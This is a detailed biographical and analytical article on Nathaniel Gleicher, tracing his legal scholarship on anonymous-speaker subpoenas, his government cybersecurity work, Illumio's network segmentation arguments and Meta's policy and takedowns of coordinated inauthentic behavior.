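# Nathaniel Gleicher: from federal cybercrime prosecutor to Meta's head of security policy

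## Legal training, federal prosecution and the White House

Nathaniel Gleicher is an engineer and lawyer who leads security policy at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He previously prosecuted cybercrime at the US Department of Justice, worked on cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House and headed cybersecurity strategy at Illumio, which sells software for protecting data centers.

At a platform company, security policy means the rules and strategy for dealing with deliberate adversaries such as hackers, covert propagandists and scammers. An influence operation, which some writers call an "information operation", is a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Attribution means establishing who is behind a hack or an influence operation, and governments sometimes announce their attributions. While at Illumio, Gleicher discussed a US statement that blamed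 Russia for leaks from American political organizations in *Next steps after attribution* (2016), a commentary for FCW. He doubted that publicity alone would stop the leaks.

The main dates of his career:

- 2003: bachelor's degree in computer science, University of Chicago
- Undated: Peace Corps volunteer on Saint Vincent, in the Caribbean; Luce Scholar in Seoul
- 2009: law degree, Yale Law School
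- Undated: cybercrime prosecutor, Department of Justice
- About 2013 to about the end of 2015: director for cybersecurity policy, National Security Council
- January 2016: head of cybersecurity strategy, Illumio
- January 2018 onward: Facebook, now Meta, at first as head of cybersecurity policy and later as head of security policy

Some of these dates are more certain than others. *John Doe Subpoenas* (Gleicher, 2008) lists the years of both degrees in an author's note, written some months before he was due to receive the law degree. *Illumio Taps Former NSC Guru as Strategy Chief* (Darrow, 2016) reported that he had spent nearly three years at the National Security Council, so he probably started there around early 2013. The month he joined Facebook comes from *Nathaniel Gleicher* on The Org, a site that compiles career profiles. According to the same profile, he taught computer science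 in the Peace Corps and advised the South Korean government as a Luce Scholar, on a fellowship that sends young Americans to work in Asia. Coursalytics' *Nathaniel Gleicher*, which reprints a biography from his time at Illumio, supports both postings and adds that he advised the Korean government on technology policy.

### Unmasking an anonymous poster

As a student, Gleicher published two pieces in the *Yale Law Journal*, which are the fullest record of his early thinking. Both start from the fact that websites and internet providers hold records that can identify people who believe they are anonymous, and that somebody has to decide who may see those records.

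The longer piece, the 2008 Note, deals with private lawsuits. Suppose a woman finds violent sexual threats against her on a message board. She cannot sue a username, so she sues a placeholder defendant, "John Doe." The lawsuit lets her use subpoenas, which are legal demands for records, to find out who Doe is, and she will often need two.

The first subpoena goes to the website for the poster's IP address, the number that identified the computer when the comment was posted. Some sites don't log these addresses. Even when a site does, the address alone isn't enough to identify the poster, because internet providers own pools of addresses and often give a customer a different one at each connection. The second subpoena therefore goes to the provider, which can look up the account that was using the address at that moment and hand over the customer's name, postal address and telephone number.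 The woman then knows only whose account it was, but Gleicher thought this would often be enough to put a real name in the complaint and continue the suit.

The poster can anonymously ask the court to quash the subpoena. This rarely happens at the first step, because a site that logs only IP addresses usually can't warn the poster. Gleicher accepted that and wanted an ordinary subpoena for the first step, with a special test only for the request that would reveal an identity.

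Not everyone agreed that the law needed a special test. In a 2004 law-review article, Michael Vogel had argued that courts should hesitate to invent new procedural rules without clear proof that the existing ones fell short. Gleicher gave three reasons why the existing rules did fall short. First, exposing a defendant can do irreparable harm, while refusing to do so leaves the plaintiff with no case. Second, the decision comes at the start of a suit, before any court has looked at the merits. Third, the person with the most to lose may never hear of it, so the judge hears only one side.

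Courts had meanwhile produced at least seven different standards in nine years. A Virginia court in 2000 asked the plaintiff for little more than a good-faith belief in the claim. A New Jersey appeals court, in *Dendrite v. Doe*, the following year, wanted notice to the poster, evidence for every element of the claim and a weighing of both sides' interests. Gleicher took the seven standards apart into six factors and rebuilt them as a test with four steps:

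1. Both the plaintiff and the company that receives the subpoena make reasonable efforts to notify the poster, including through the medium where the contested message appeared. The poster then gets a reasonable time to respond. Gleicher wanted courts to be suspicious of anything under two weeks.
2. The plaintiff produces prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would win if nobody answered it, for each element of the claim within the plaintiff's control. A public figure who is suing over public speech has to do more, and must also state specific facts that create a "strong inference" of the elements outside his or her control.
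3. The plaintiff shows that each item of information requested is necessary to identify the poster, and that the poster's identity is central to the case.
4. If the first three steps give no clear answer, the court weighs the hardships and free-speech interests on each side and favors whichever party has more at stake.

### Why critics of the powerful get more protection

The extra burden on public figures in the second step is Gleicher's main addition to what courts were already doing. American law protects anonymous speech largely because anonymity brings more people into public debate. Gleicher argued that harassment can instead frighten its targets offline. He cited a volunteer group, Working to Halt Online Abuse, which reported that more than seventy percent of the victims it had worked with since 2000 were women. A judge who protects a harasser's anonymity in the name of free speech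 may therefore reduce speech overall. Criticism of a politician or a large corporation does not have this effect, and courts have been most willing to protect that kind of speech.

To tell the two apart, he borrowed the public-figure doctrine from defamation law, which requires a public figure who sues to prove "actual malice," meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The Supreme Court justified this in 1974 on the grounds that public figures have usually chosen publicity and have the media access to answer back. Gleicher argued that both reasons are weaker online. Anyone can publish a reply, so fame is less of an advantage, and a single video can make someone famous who never sought it, such as a schoolboy who had filmed himself playing a Jedi with a golf club. He wanted courts to be slow to call someone a public figure because of online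 speech. He thought a target who merely answers an attack should remain a private figure, because otherwise victims would learn to keep quiet or go straight to court.

Vogel had already pointed out that malice is hard to prove when the speaker is a stranger. In 2005, when a city councilman named Patrick Cahill sought to unmask a critic on a blog, the Delaware Supreme Court excused plaintiffs from proving anything that depended on knowing who the speaker was. Gleicher thought this lowered the standard in exactly the cases where it was meant to be high. He took his "strong inference" test from securities-fraud law, where the plaintiff's explanation must be at least as compelling as any innocent one. Under this test, a councilman in Cahill's position would have had to argue malice from the posts and their circumstances. Gleicher acknowledged that this was a heavy demand and confined it to public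 figures for that reason.

Vogel also objected to balancing tests because they let a judge use discretion to stop a case even after agreeing that the plaintiff had a viable claim. Delaware had dropped the balancing step as a needless complication, but an Arizona court restored it in 2007 so that judges could consider factors such as the consequences for the speaker. Gleicher conceded that balancing gives judges broad power with less accountability than a fixed rule. He kept it because technology and facts vary too much for any list to cover every situation, such as a threat of bodily harm to the exposed poster, but he confined it to close cases. This only partly meets the objection, because the judge who does the balancing also decides whether the case is close.

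### The AutoAdmit case

Gleicher applied his test to a real dispute over AutoAdmit, a message board popular with law students. Some users had posted sexual threats and fantasies about named women. Two of the women asked the site's administrators to remove the posts, then spoke to the *Washington Post* and others, and sued in 2007.

On January 25, 2008, the plaintiffs posted notice of the coming subpoenas on AutoAdmit. On February 1, they subpoenaed AT&T, the internet provider of a poster called "AK47." AT&T notified the customer on February 7 and set a February 25 deadline for objections. AK47 moved to quash the subpoena on the day of the deadline, and the federal court in Connecticut denied the motion on June 13.

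Gleicher thought the notice step was easily met, because the poster had a month from the public posting and eighteen days from AT&T's letter, and did respond. The second step was harder because the women had given interviews, and one had written a law-journal article about her experience that included some discussion of legal remedies. Gleicher thought they were still not public figures, because they had talked mostly about their own situation, on a handful of occasions, and then stopped. He also reasoned that an academic article reaches few readers and that their attackers had made them prominent in the first place. As private people, they needed only prima facie evidence of libel, and no element of libel in Connecticut depended on the poster's identity. The court also found that they had made that showing. The subpoena sought a name, an address, a telephone number and an email address,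 which satisfied the third step, so the fourth never came up.

The test works smoothly in this example, but the case is an easy one. The plaintiffs were private and the claim did not depend on the poster's state of mind, so neither the strong-inference rule nor the balancing that Vogel distrusted was needed. Cahill's suit would have been a harder test of both.

### The search-engine user in the Stored Communications Act

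In *Neither a Customer Nor a Subscriber Be*, Gleicher (2009) turned from private plaintiffs to the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 federal statute that limits what internet companies may voluntarily disclose about their users and what the government may compel them to disclose. In 1976, the Supreme Court had ruled that bank customers have no privacy interest in records their bank holds, and the same reasoning threatened the privacy of messages stored on an internet company's computers.

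Most of those limits, however, apply to information about a "subscriber to or customer of" the service, and the Act defines neither word. This hardly mattered in 1986, when the internet had about 2,300 host computers and people logged in to each service they used. By 2009 a person could use a search engine without paying or registering, while the company kept a record of every query.

Courts give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, so Gleicher looked up how "customer" and "subscriber" were ordinarily used. Court rulings and the 1979 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* define a customer as someone who buys things or does regular business with a firm, which seems to exclude the user of a free search engine. "Subscriber" is looser, but judges had generally looked for a contract or a deliberate act of signing up, as an Iowa court did for newspapers in 1895. Reading one issue does not make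 someone a subscriber, and Gleicher thought that visiting a website, even repeatedly, was much the same. A federal judge had recently treated people who posted videos on YouTube as subscribers, but posters have to register and viewers do not. The statute's separate definition of "user" was the most awkward evidence, because it implies that "customer or subscriber" means something narrower.

This was a prediction about how judges would read the Act, based mainly on dictionaries and cases on other subjects, since hardly any court had considered the question. Gleicher saw a danger that a company might hand over search records that the law did not clearly protect, or resist a lawful police request because the law did not clearly apply.

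Gleicher proposed amending the Act to cover information about any user of a covered service. He preferred this to waiting for the courts, which would have to rule on each new kind of website and might disagree with one another. The Act's definition of a user requires "duly authorized" use, and a company could exploit that phrase by calling any unexpected behavior unauthorized. Gleicher proposed reading it generously, so that a person would lose protection only for something like hacking, the digital equivalent of trespass. He acknowledged that the amendment would not reach every company, because the Act applies to two categories of service that Congress based on 1986 technology, and a company outside both would still not be covered.

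### The Justice Department and the National Security Council

After writing about how others obtain identifying records, Gleicher joined the Justice Department, which seeks such records. Few details of his work there are public. According to USENIX's *Nathaniel Gleicher*, a 2017 conference biography, he investigated and prosecuted domestic and international cybercrime. Franklin, in *Security in Knowing*, introduced him as a former senior counsel in the department's "computer crimes division," and The Org lists him with the same title in the Criminal Division. Franklin may have meant that division's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, but Gleicher's biographies do not name the section. No known court filing or press release names him as a prosecutor in a particular case.

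Gleicher was next director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president across the government. Darrow reported that he answered to Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator. Daniel had been a national security budget official until 2012. That year, according to Federal Times (2014), he took charge of developing national cybersecurity strategy and seeing that the agencies carried it out. That effort led to a 2013 executive order on protecting critical infrastructure.

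The Aspen Institute's *Nathaniel Gleicher* lists encryption, cyber deterrence, internet governance and network security as subjects on which he developed government policy. Sched's *Nathaniel Gleicher*, a 2019 conference biography, lists the same four in nearly identical words, so the two probably come from one text supplied by Gleicher or his employer and count as a single piece of evidence.

Some of the work around Gleicher concerned internet governance, the question of who sets the network's shared rules. In April 2014 Daniel led the American delegation to NETmundial, a meeting of governments, companies and civil groups in São Paulo, according to NTIA's *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial* (2014). It is unknown whether Gleicher helped prepare for the meeting, or what part he had in the other three subjects.

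Gleicher made his own views on deterrence, the attempt to make the consequences of an attack outweigh its gains, public after he had left for Illumio. In the 2016 commentary for FCW, he recommended responding to Russia's leaks with sanctions under a recent executive order. He liked the order because it applied to what attackers had done, regardless of their nationality.

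## Cybersecurity strategy at Illumio

After leaving the National Security Council, Gleicher joined Illumio, which announced his appointment as head of cybersecurity strategy on January 13, 2016. Illumio (2016) said he would represent the company in public discussions of cybersecurity policy and oversee how its technology fit into customers' security strategies. He also led a team that looked for weaknesses in data centers and used its findings in his writing. He held the job for about two years. Illumio (2018) named Jonathan Reiber, a former Pentagon official, to the post in June 2018.

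Gleicher told Darrow that he was moving to the private sector to make sure defenders had tools that let them move as fast as attackers. He had seen the imbalance early on, as a Peace Corps volunteer. He built a network of 85 computers for a Caribbean college, and someone broke into it less than five minutes after it went online. He told this story in an interview for *Learning from the US Secret Service how to protect your enterprise*, a blog post about his ideas, and said he needed several tries to close the holes.

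### How an intruder moves through a network

An organization's perimeter is the boundary between its network and the internet. Intruders often get past it by phishing, sending a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious link. This usually gives them a single account or computer, which may hold nothing of value. They then explore the network, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine, which specialists call lateral movement. After weeks or months they find what they want and steal it, destroy it or hold it for ransom.

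In The Cipher Brief's account, hackers used stolen credentials to enter the local network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) around May 7, 2014, and planted malware and a backdoor, a hidden route for taking data out. They began copying background investigation files on July 3 and continued into August. In October they moved to an Interior Department data center that held OPM's personnel records, and they took those records on December 15. OPM discovered the breach on April 15, 2015, eleven months after the break-in. By then the hackers had personal data on 22 million people.

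### How segmentation limits that movement

Illumio sold segmentation software, which divides a network into parts and blocks traffic between them unless the owner has approved it.

Suppose a data center has 100 servers and each can contact the other 99. That makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 one-way connections. If the owner splits the servers into ten isolated groups of ten, each server can contact only the nine others in its group, which leaves 100 × 9 = 900 connections. An intruder who takes over one server can then reach nine others directly instead of 99.

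Groups of servers can't be completely isolated, because a website has to get its data from somewhere. The owner might let the web servers contact the application servers, and let only the application servers contact the customer database. An intruder on a web server has to break into an application server before trying the database. The extra step takes time and gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder. Blocked connection attempts are also useful warnings, since legitimate programs should rarely make them.

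Gleicher argued that data center owners could close most connections without losing much, because they weren't using them. In a column for SecurityWeek, he wrote that data centers with as few as 100 servers regularly had hundreds of thousands of open pathways, and that many organizations used fewer than 3 percent of theirs. He counted ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts different kinds of traffic, so one pair of servers could account for many pathways. In a 2017 talk, he described a data center with 3,500 servers and over 37 million open pathways, and said normal operations used under 1 percent of them. He was probably counting ports there too, since 3,500 servers form only about 12.2 million one-way pairs.

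A low rate of use doesn't prove that the remaining connections are safe to close. A backup system or a year-end accounting program may need a connection only a few times a year, and it will fail at those times if the owner has closed that connection.

Segmentation doesn't prevent the first break-in, and intruders can still use any connections that stay open, where a stolen password can make them look like employees. In the OPM case, segmentation might have blocked the move to the Interior Department's data center, but OPM kept its own records there and presumably needed some connection to them.

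In 2017 a misconfigured Amazon storage service exposed data on about six million Verizon customers. Gleicher told Franklin that this kind of storage is private by default and that someone had changed the setting. He took the case as evidence that people who manage security by hand will eventually make a mistake. The breach involved no movement between machines, so it is also a counterexample to his claim in the interview for *Learning from the US Secret Service how to protect your enterprise* that "every breach relies on lateral movement."

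In a press release, Illumio's chief commercial officer, Alan Cohen, called the company's software an MRI machine for the data center. Illumio said the software protected the 80 percent of data center and cloud traffic that perimeter defenses miss, and that customers could use it without changing their applications or infrastructure. The release gave no test results to support these claims.

### Lessons from the Secret Service

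Gleicher made his broader case at Enigma, a security conference run by the computing association USENIX, on January 31, 2017. He had given an earlier version of the talk in San Francisco the previous September, and Illumio advertised it in *Why Dont We Protect Our Data Like the Secret Service* (2016).

In the abstract of *What Cybersecurity Can Learn from the Secret Service* (2017), Gleicher wrote that an intruder has to be right only once to get into a network, but risks exposure with every move after that. Defenders should therefore have the advantage, but in practice they didn't. He wrote that intruders had spent more than a year inside the Democratic National Committee and six months inside the Office of Personnel Management. The Secret Service, by contrast, accepts that people can climb the White House fence and catches them on the other side.

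He explained the method more fully in an interview for McKinsey's *Finding a strategic cybersecurity model*, using the example of a president speaking in an auditorium. Agents arrive months ahead and map every way someone could reach the stage. They lock doors and close off blocks of seats, so that they might have 20 routes to watch instead of 100. Anyone who then appears in a closed section has broken a rule, and the agents can act at once. If they instead put a metal detector at every seat, they would spend the evening checking false alarms from heavy watches and loose change.

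Gleicher thought most companies had chosen to focus on detecting intruders. He said organizations received 500 to 1,000 critical security alerts a day and could investigate about 1 percent of them. In his view, physical security teams put most of their effort into understanding a place, less into controlling it, and the least into detecting intruders and responding to them. He told Franklin that cybersecurity teams did the reverse.

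Gleicher told the Enigma audience that the average attacker spent 146 days in a data center before discovery, while an attacker facing the Secret Service would rarely last 46 seconds. The Register's *Wanna protect your data center?* (2017) objected that the two situations weren't comparable. The 146-day figure is close to the average of about 150 days that Dark Reading's *Harvest Season* took from a 2016 report by Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches. The 46-second figure describes someone running across a lawn in view of armed guards. A hacker with a stolen password is more like a visitor with a stolen staff pass, who might last much longer.

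IT World Canada's *Putting a new face on old lessons* said the advice was not new but might help staff see their daily work differently. Gleicher would have agreed with much of that. He told Franklin that the measures that would trouble even the National Security Agency's hackers had been familiar for years, including strong passwords, prompt patching and segmentation. He thought the hard part was getting a large organization to carry them out everywhere.

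That difficulty is the most serious problem with the analogy. The Secret Service prepares one room for one person on a known date, while a company's network runs continuously and changes all the time. When The Register asked whether an average data center manager could map and lock down a whole network, Gleicher acknowledged it was a massive undertaking and that mapping alone often took a very long time. He also told Franklin that people could not keep detailed rules up to date by hand. He wanted managers to state a policy in general terms and have software turn it into specific rules. He hoped artificial intelligence would make complex networks simple enough for people to spot what was out of place.

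His argument therefore depends on how well such software works in ordinary companies, which remains unsettled despite wide adoption. Illumio (2026) reported in March that 93 percent of organizations in its research used at least one form of microsegmentation, which applies the same idea to small groups of servers or single applications. It added that adoption alone did not guarantee results.

### Why a leak is harder to repair than a theft

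Gleicher had already applied this thinking to politics. In August 2016, after hackers stole and leaked DNC files, he argued in *Hacks and the asymmetry of disclosure* (Gleicher, 2016) that it is much easier to disclose information than to correct it. Once private records are public, nobody can erase the impression they leave, even if some of them are false. Reports suggested that some of the DNC files might have been altered before their release. Gleicher noted no sign that anything pivotal had been changed, but he warned that leakers could add material, edit it or publish only the damaging parts.

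Gleicher concluded that defenders have to act before a leak, because a victim can't undo one. He argued that leakers need long and widespread access, since they have to find revealing material on many systems and understand an organization's internal discussions well enough to present them as they wish. Researchers had put the average time intruders stayed hidden as high as 200 days. If defenders could cut this to days, intruders would have to hurry and take more risks, and more of them would fail. Besides segmentation, he recommended tripwires on the pathways between servers, tighter limits on what each user can reach, and prompt patching. He didn't expect these measures to stop every sophisticated attacker.

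The theft of emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, is the best evidence against the claim about long access. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Russian military intelligence officers got into his account with one phishing email and took more than 50,000 messages two days later. They did not need to watch the campaign for months, because a mailbox already contains a long record of its owner's discussions. Segmenting a data center would not have helped, but stronger login protection probably would have.

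The DNC case fits his account better. Good Morning America, citing the US indictment of the Russian officers, reported that they first broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, a separate party body, and recorded an employee's keystrokes as she typed her passwords. On April 18, 2016, they used stolen credentials to get from there into the DNC, which is the kind of lateral movement he described. But DNC files were already appearing in public in June, so these officers needed about two months. The figure of more than a year in his Enigma abstract probably includes earlier intruders. His advice is sound for attackers who have to search a network, but much weaker when everything they want is in one person's inbox.

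### Deterring Russia with other countries

In October 2016, after the US government blamed Russia for the leaks, Gleicher shifted his focus from blocking such operations to discouraging them. Some Americans wanted to respond by leaking information about corruption in Russia or bank accounts linked to Vladimir Putin. Gleicher wrote in FCW that such disclosures could be useful as part of a wider response, but that trading leaks might suit Putin, who seemed to want the American and Russian political systems to look equally corrupt.

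He therefore recommended combining any cyber response with sanctions and closer work with NATO allies. He also wanted the United States to act together with other countries and to condemn election interference in general, without casting Russia as the enemy. He gave the example of Ecuador, which had restricted Julian Assange's internet access at its London embassy after Assange's organization, WikiLeaks, published the stolen material. Ecuador had cited the principle that states should not intervene in one another's affairs. Gleicher thought that the more countries took this position, the less the dispute would look like one between only the United States and Russia.

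His preference for measures outside cyberspace was not unusual. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Attributing a Cyberattack to Russia*, published the same month, judged a non-cyber response most likely. However, the sanctions order he favored was a poor fit for the offense. Reason's *Obama Response to Alleged Russian Hacking Undermines Confidence in U.S. Government* explained that the 2015 order dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure, attacks that flood networks with traffic, and corporate and financial espionage. President Obama had to add election interference to it in December 2016.

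He then used the amended order against two Russian intelligence services, three companies and four military intelligence officers, according to The CyberWire. TechCentral's *Russian hacks* (2016) reported that he also expelled 35 Russian operatives and released technical evidence about the hacking.

These measures do not seem to have deterred Russia. In *The U.S. Election Hacks, Cybersecurity, and International Law*, the law professor Fidler wrote that Russia dismissed the sanctions as insignificant, in anticipation of Donald Trump taking office. He also doubted that norms, the shared rules of conduct that Gleicher wanted other countries to defend, did much to deter hacking. Governments had agreed in 2013 that international law applied in cyberspace, but serious state hacking continued. According to Carlin and Newman in *2018 and Beyond*, US director of national intelligence Dan Coats told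 senators in February 2018 that Russia regarded its past efforts as successful and saw that year's midterm elections as a potential target.

This is strong evidence against the sanctions Obama imposed and weaker evidence against Gleicher's whole proposal. The December measures were American and came after the election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Containing Russia, Again* called the US response "grossly inadequate," partly because it was so late and limited. An earlier response by many countries might have worked better, but Gleicher did not explain how to persuade them to join or what they should do if Russia ignored them. A commentary in War on the Rocks favored a more forceful approach, with the United States openly claiming credit for cyber operations against Russia to make its later threats believable. That would have risked the tit-for-tat exchange Gleicher wanted to avoid.

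## How Facebook found and removed influence operations

Gleicher joined Facebook in January 2018 as its first head of cybersecurity policy, and by December 2019 his title was head of security policy. According to Bing's *Facebook hires first ever head of cybersecurity policy*, his team belonged to the product policy group, which helps write the platform's security rules.

Russian groups used Facebook in two ways during the 2016 election. The military intelligence officers who hacked the Democrats also used social media to interest journalists in the stolen emails. The Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts, tried to inflame divisions among Americans. Facebook's security staff described both campaigns in posts (Facebook, 2018). François and douek (2021) write in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that before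 the election, the big platforms generally had no clear rules against such operations and no teams in charge of preventing them.

Gleicher's team coordinated the company's work against influence operations and enforced its rule against them. Meta's David Agranovich said in Canadian parliamentary testimony, published by openparliament.ca, that investigators, some with backgrounds in digital forensics or law enforcement, traced the networks, and engineers then built the lessons into Facebook's products. Gleicher signed many of the takedown announcements, but he shared the work behind them with others.

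### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behavior

Facebook called what it was removing coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. Meta's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) used the term that July, when the company took down 32 Pages and accounts. In December, Gleicher (2018) released a video to explain it. The Intercept quoted him as saying that CIB meant groups of pages or people working together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing." This definition was so broad that, taken literally, it would cover a restaurant whose staff posed as diners and praised the food.

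The policy update of October 2019 was narrower. Gleicher, in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, set out different treatment for different kinds of deception:

- **Domestic campaigns with no government behind them** counted as CIB if fake accounts were central to the operation. Facebook would remove all the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, including the real ones.
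- **Foreign campaigns, and governments targeting their own citizens,** got the broadest penalties. Facebook would also remove everything else on its platforms that belonged to the people and organizations responsible, and would announce the removal at once.
- **Lesser inauthentic behavior**, such as spam and fake engagement, did not depend mainly on fake accounts. Penalties ranged from a warning or reduced distribution to removal.

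A year later, Gleicher wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that the lesser kind of inauthentic behavior mostly aims to get content seen by more people, often for money. Spammers abroad may post about American politics just to draw readers to websites full of ads, and can look like foreign propagandists at first glance.

Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined CIB as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the center. Gleicher later gave the same definition to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. He also testified that Meta had disabled almost two billion fake accounts that year, over 99 percent of them before anyone reported them. That figure covers fake accounts of every kind, so it is a poor measure of influence operations. The wording had changed again by the *H1 2026 Adversarial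 Threat Report* (2026), which described networks that work together to mislead people using false identities and no longer mentioned a strategic goal.

Under all these versions, Facebook judges accounts by their behavior, regardless of whether their posts are true. Gleicher's reason was that most posts in these campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable if genuine users had written them. For example, if one office abroad runs fifty accounts that pose as neighbors in Ohio and complain about food prices, the accounts are deceptive even if the complaint is accurate. The rule therefore lets Facebook act without judging whether political claims are true.

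It also leaves out a lot of propaganda, because a government can spread the same message under its own name. This came up at *Emerging Trends in Online Foreign Influence Operations* (2020), a House Intelligence Committee hearing held by video on June 18, 2020. Twitter's Nick Pickles said some operators had moved from fake accounts to openly state-run ones, partly because the platforms had clamped down. In *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher*, Gleicher (2020) told the committee that his work dealt with adversarial threats to Facebook's products. According to The Hill, he said his team was seeing inauthentic behavior around COVID-19.

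### How a takedown works

A takedown starts with a lead, which can come from Facebook's own systems and staff or from outsiders. In July 2018 the security company FireEye told Facebook about a network of Pages and accounts from Iran, and Facebook's investigators then found more. Gleicher wrote that year that tips from governments were valuable because law enforcement could see connections outside Facebook. He added that the company had to vet those tips and that it turned down government requests it considered too broad.

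In late 2025, Meta removed an Iranian network that it had found during an internal investigation into suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in the region. Its automated systems had picked up the activity early. Meta said it had caught the operation in its infancy, which was true only on its own platforms, because the operators had started on X in 2024 with dozens of accounts posing as Americans and sharing one another's posts.

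Investigators next have to work out which accounts belong together. The Iranian operators used clean devices and routed their traffic through proxies, computers that hide where a connection comes from. Investigators looked for technical traces and habits that the accounts shared, and found two kinds of account. "Creators" wrote posts and had detailed life stories. One posed as an American political scientist with a PhD, and another as an Albanian cartoonist. "Amplifiers" were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular.

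The creators criticized Israel and US foreign policy. They often reshared posts by real pro-Palestinian figures and tagged them, probably hoping to be reshared in return. They also posted general news. Agranovich told reporters that such operations often try to build credibility first, according to The Record.

Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, said in 2018 that investigators usually wait to remove an operation while they are still learning about it, because a removal tips off the operators. They act immediately if someone may be in physical danger, and an approaching event can also lead them to act sooner. Facebook carried out its July 2018 takedown early because protests were planned in Washington the following week.

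Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until August 2018, sorted the evidence for attribution into four kinds: political motive, coordination between groups, working methods and technical traces. He thought a company should not comment on a government's motives, because it has no spies or intercepted communications to go on, or rely on methods alone, because others can copy them. In the July 2018 case, a known Internet Research Agency account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, and the methods looked similar to the agency's, but Stamos declined to name anyone. Facebook could still remove the network because its rule required proof of deception, not of who was responsible. In the Iranian case, Meta named only "individuals in Iran," a weaker claim than blaming the Iranian government.

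Meta then removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. About 15 accounts followed the Pages, and about 41,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network had bought no ads. Meta said real communities had barely engaged with it. That is hard to reconcile with 41,000 followers unless many of them were fake or paid no attention, and Meta did not publish a breakdown.

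Meta shares public posts from removed networks with vetted researchers through an archive, and publishes technical indicators for other security teams. It also exchanges leads with other companies. It told OpenAI about a Russian network aimed at African countries, and OpenAI removed it from its services. Information from OpenAI later led Meta to a Russian operation built around an invented think tank, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta also sends leads to law enforcement, since it can close accounts but cannot impose sanctions like those Gleicher had recommended against Russia in 2016.

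Meta now publishes its findings less often. Meta (2026) lists individual announcements in 2018 and 2019, monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior from early 2020, quarterly adversarial threat reports from 2022 and half-yearly ones by 2026. It reported the Iranian network in March 2026, months after removing it.

By then the operators had tried to come back. They stopped building elaborate characters and made new accounts quickly. Some commented on protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, perhaps for later use. Meta's software caught some of the accounts, and its staff removed the others they could link to the network.

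### What the numbers measure

Gleicher wrote in October 2019 that Facebook had taken down over 50 networks in the previous year. The company's May 2021 report counted more than 150 since 2017, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) counted 52 networks for 2021. By August 2026, Meta was reporting hundreds of operations from 81 countries, including 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China.

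None of these figures measures an effect on opinions. A higher count could mean more operations, better detection or a looser definition. In *Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Hearing on Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Francois and Nimmo (2019) counted 12,085 accounts, Pages and groups in two years of Facebook's CIB announcements, with just over 40 million followers. They called follower counts a "very imperfect proxy" for impact, because an operation may target a single protest movement or journalist.

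The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. In August 2026, Meta announced that it had removed another Iranian network, which had only 35 accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed its Instagram memes, nearly twice as many as followed the larger network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that Meta rated the network's reach "moderate." The operators also tried to work with politicians and news outlets, but every attempt failed.

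Publicizing influence operations also carries a risk. Facebook's May 2021 report warned of "perception hacking," in which operators exploit the fear of foreign influence to look more powerful than they are. Gleicher had described something similar around the 2018 midterms, when he said officials, companies and journalists worked together to counter a false impression of massive reach.

### Disputes over enforcement

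Many critics found the rule unclear. *Hoodwinked* (2020), by ISD, a research group that studies online manipulation, called it "still somewhat cloaked in mystery." François and douek argued that ambiguities in Facebook, Twitter and Google's policies could distort what the companies looked for and what the public understood. The communication scholar Shannon McGregor pointed out that political campaigns routinely organize their supporters' posts.

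In July 2021 Evelyn Douek and Quinta Jurecic argued with Gleicher about the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) on a Lawfare podcast, *Coordinating Inauthentic Behavior With Facebook's Head of Security Policy* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021). He maintained that it described a particularly troubling type of influence operation. In a report that May, Facebook had limited the term to operations in which fake accounts were "central" and acknowledged that many deceptive efforts did not qualify. That definition answers McGregor's point, since it excludes volunteers posting under their own names. But somebody still has to decide when fake accounts are central, and Facebook holds most of the evidence. The company investigates, decides and often names those responsible, whereas in his 2008 article Gleicher had wanted a judge to decide whether to unmask an anonymous speaker.

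Facebook's emphasis on fake accounts kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection, according to a leaked internal report on the "Stop the Steal" campaign, which preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Other critics thought Facebook went easier on Americans. In 2019, The Intercept reported on sworn testimony by Joe Halderman of Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover videos. He said the group sometimes created Facebook pages for invented people to convince its targets that they were real. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which was a Facebook partner, said this was coordinated inauthentic behavior "under any reasonable definition." Facebook did not comment.

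Brooking was right about the definition in the 2018 video. The case is less clear under the October 2019 version, because Project Veritas mainly deceived people in person and used the profiles to support the deception. That update said the rules applied to domestic groups but did not mention Project Veritas. Later removals are better evidence that Facebook was willing to act against more than the foreign groups it usually targeted. In 2026, for example, Meta took down a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that promoted support for Ukraine's military. This does not show whether the company treated American groups as strictly as foreign ones.

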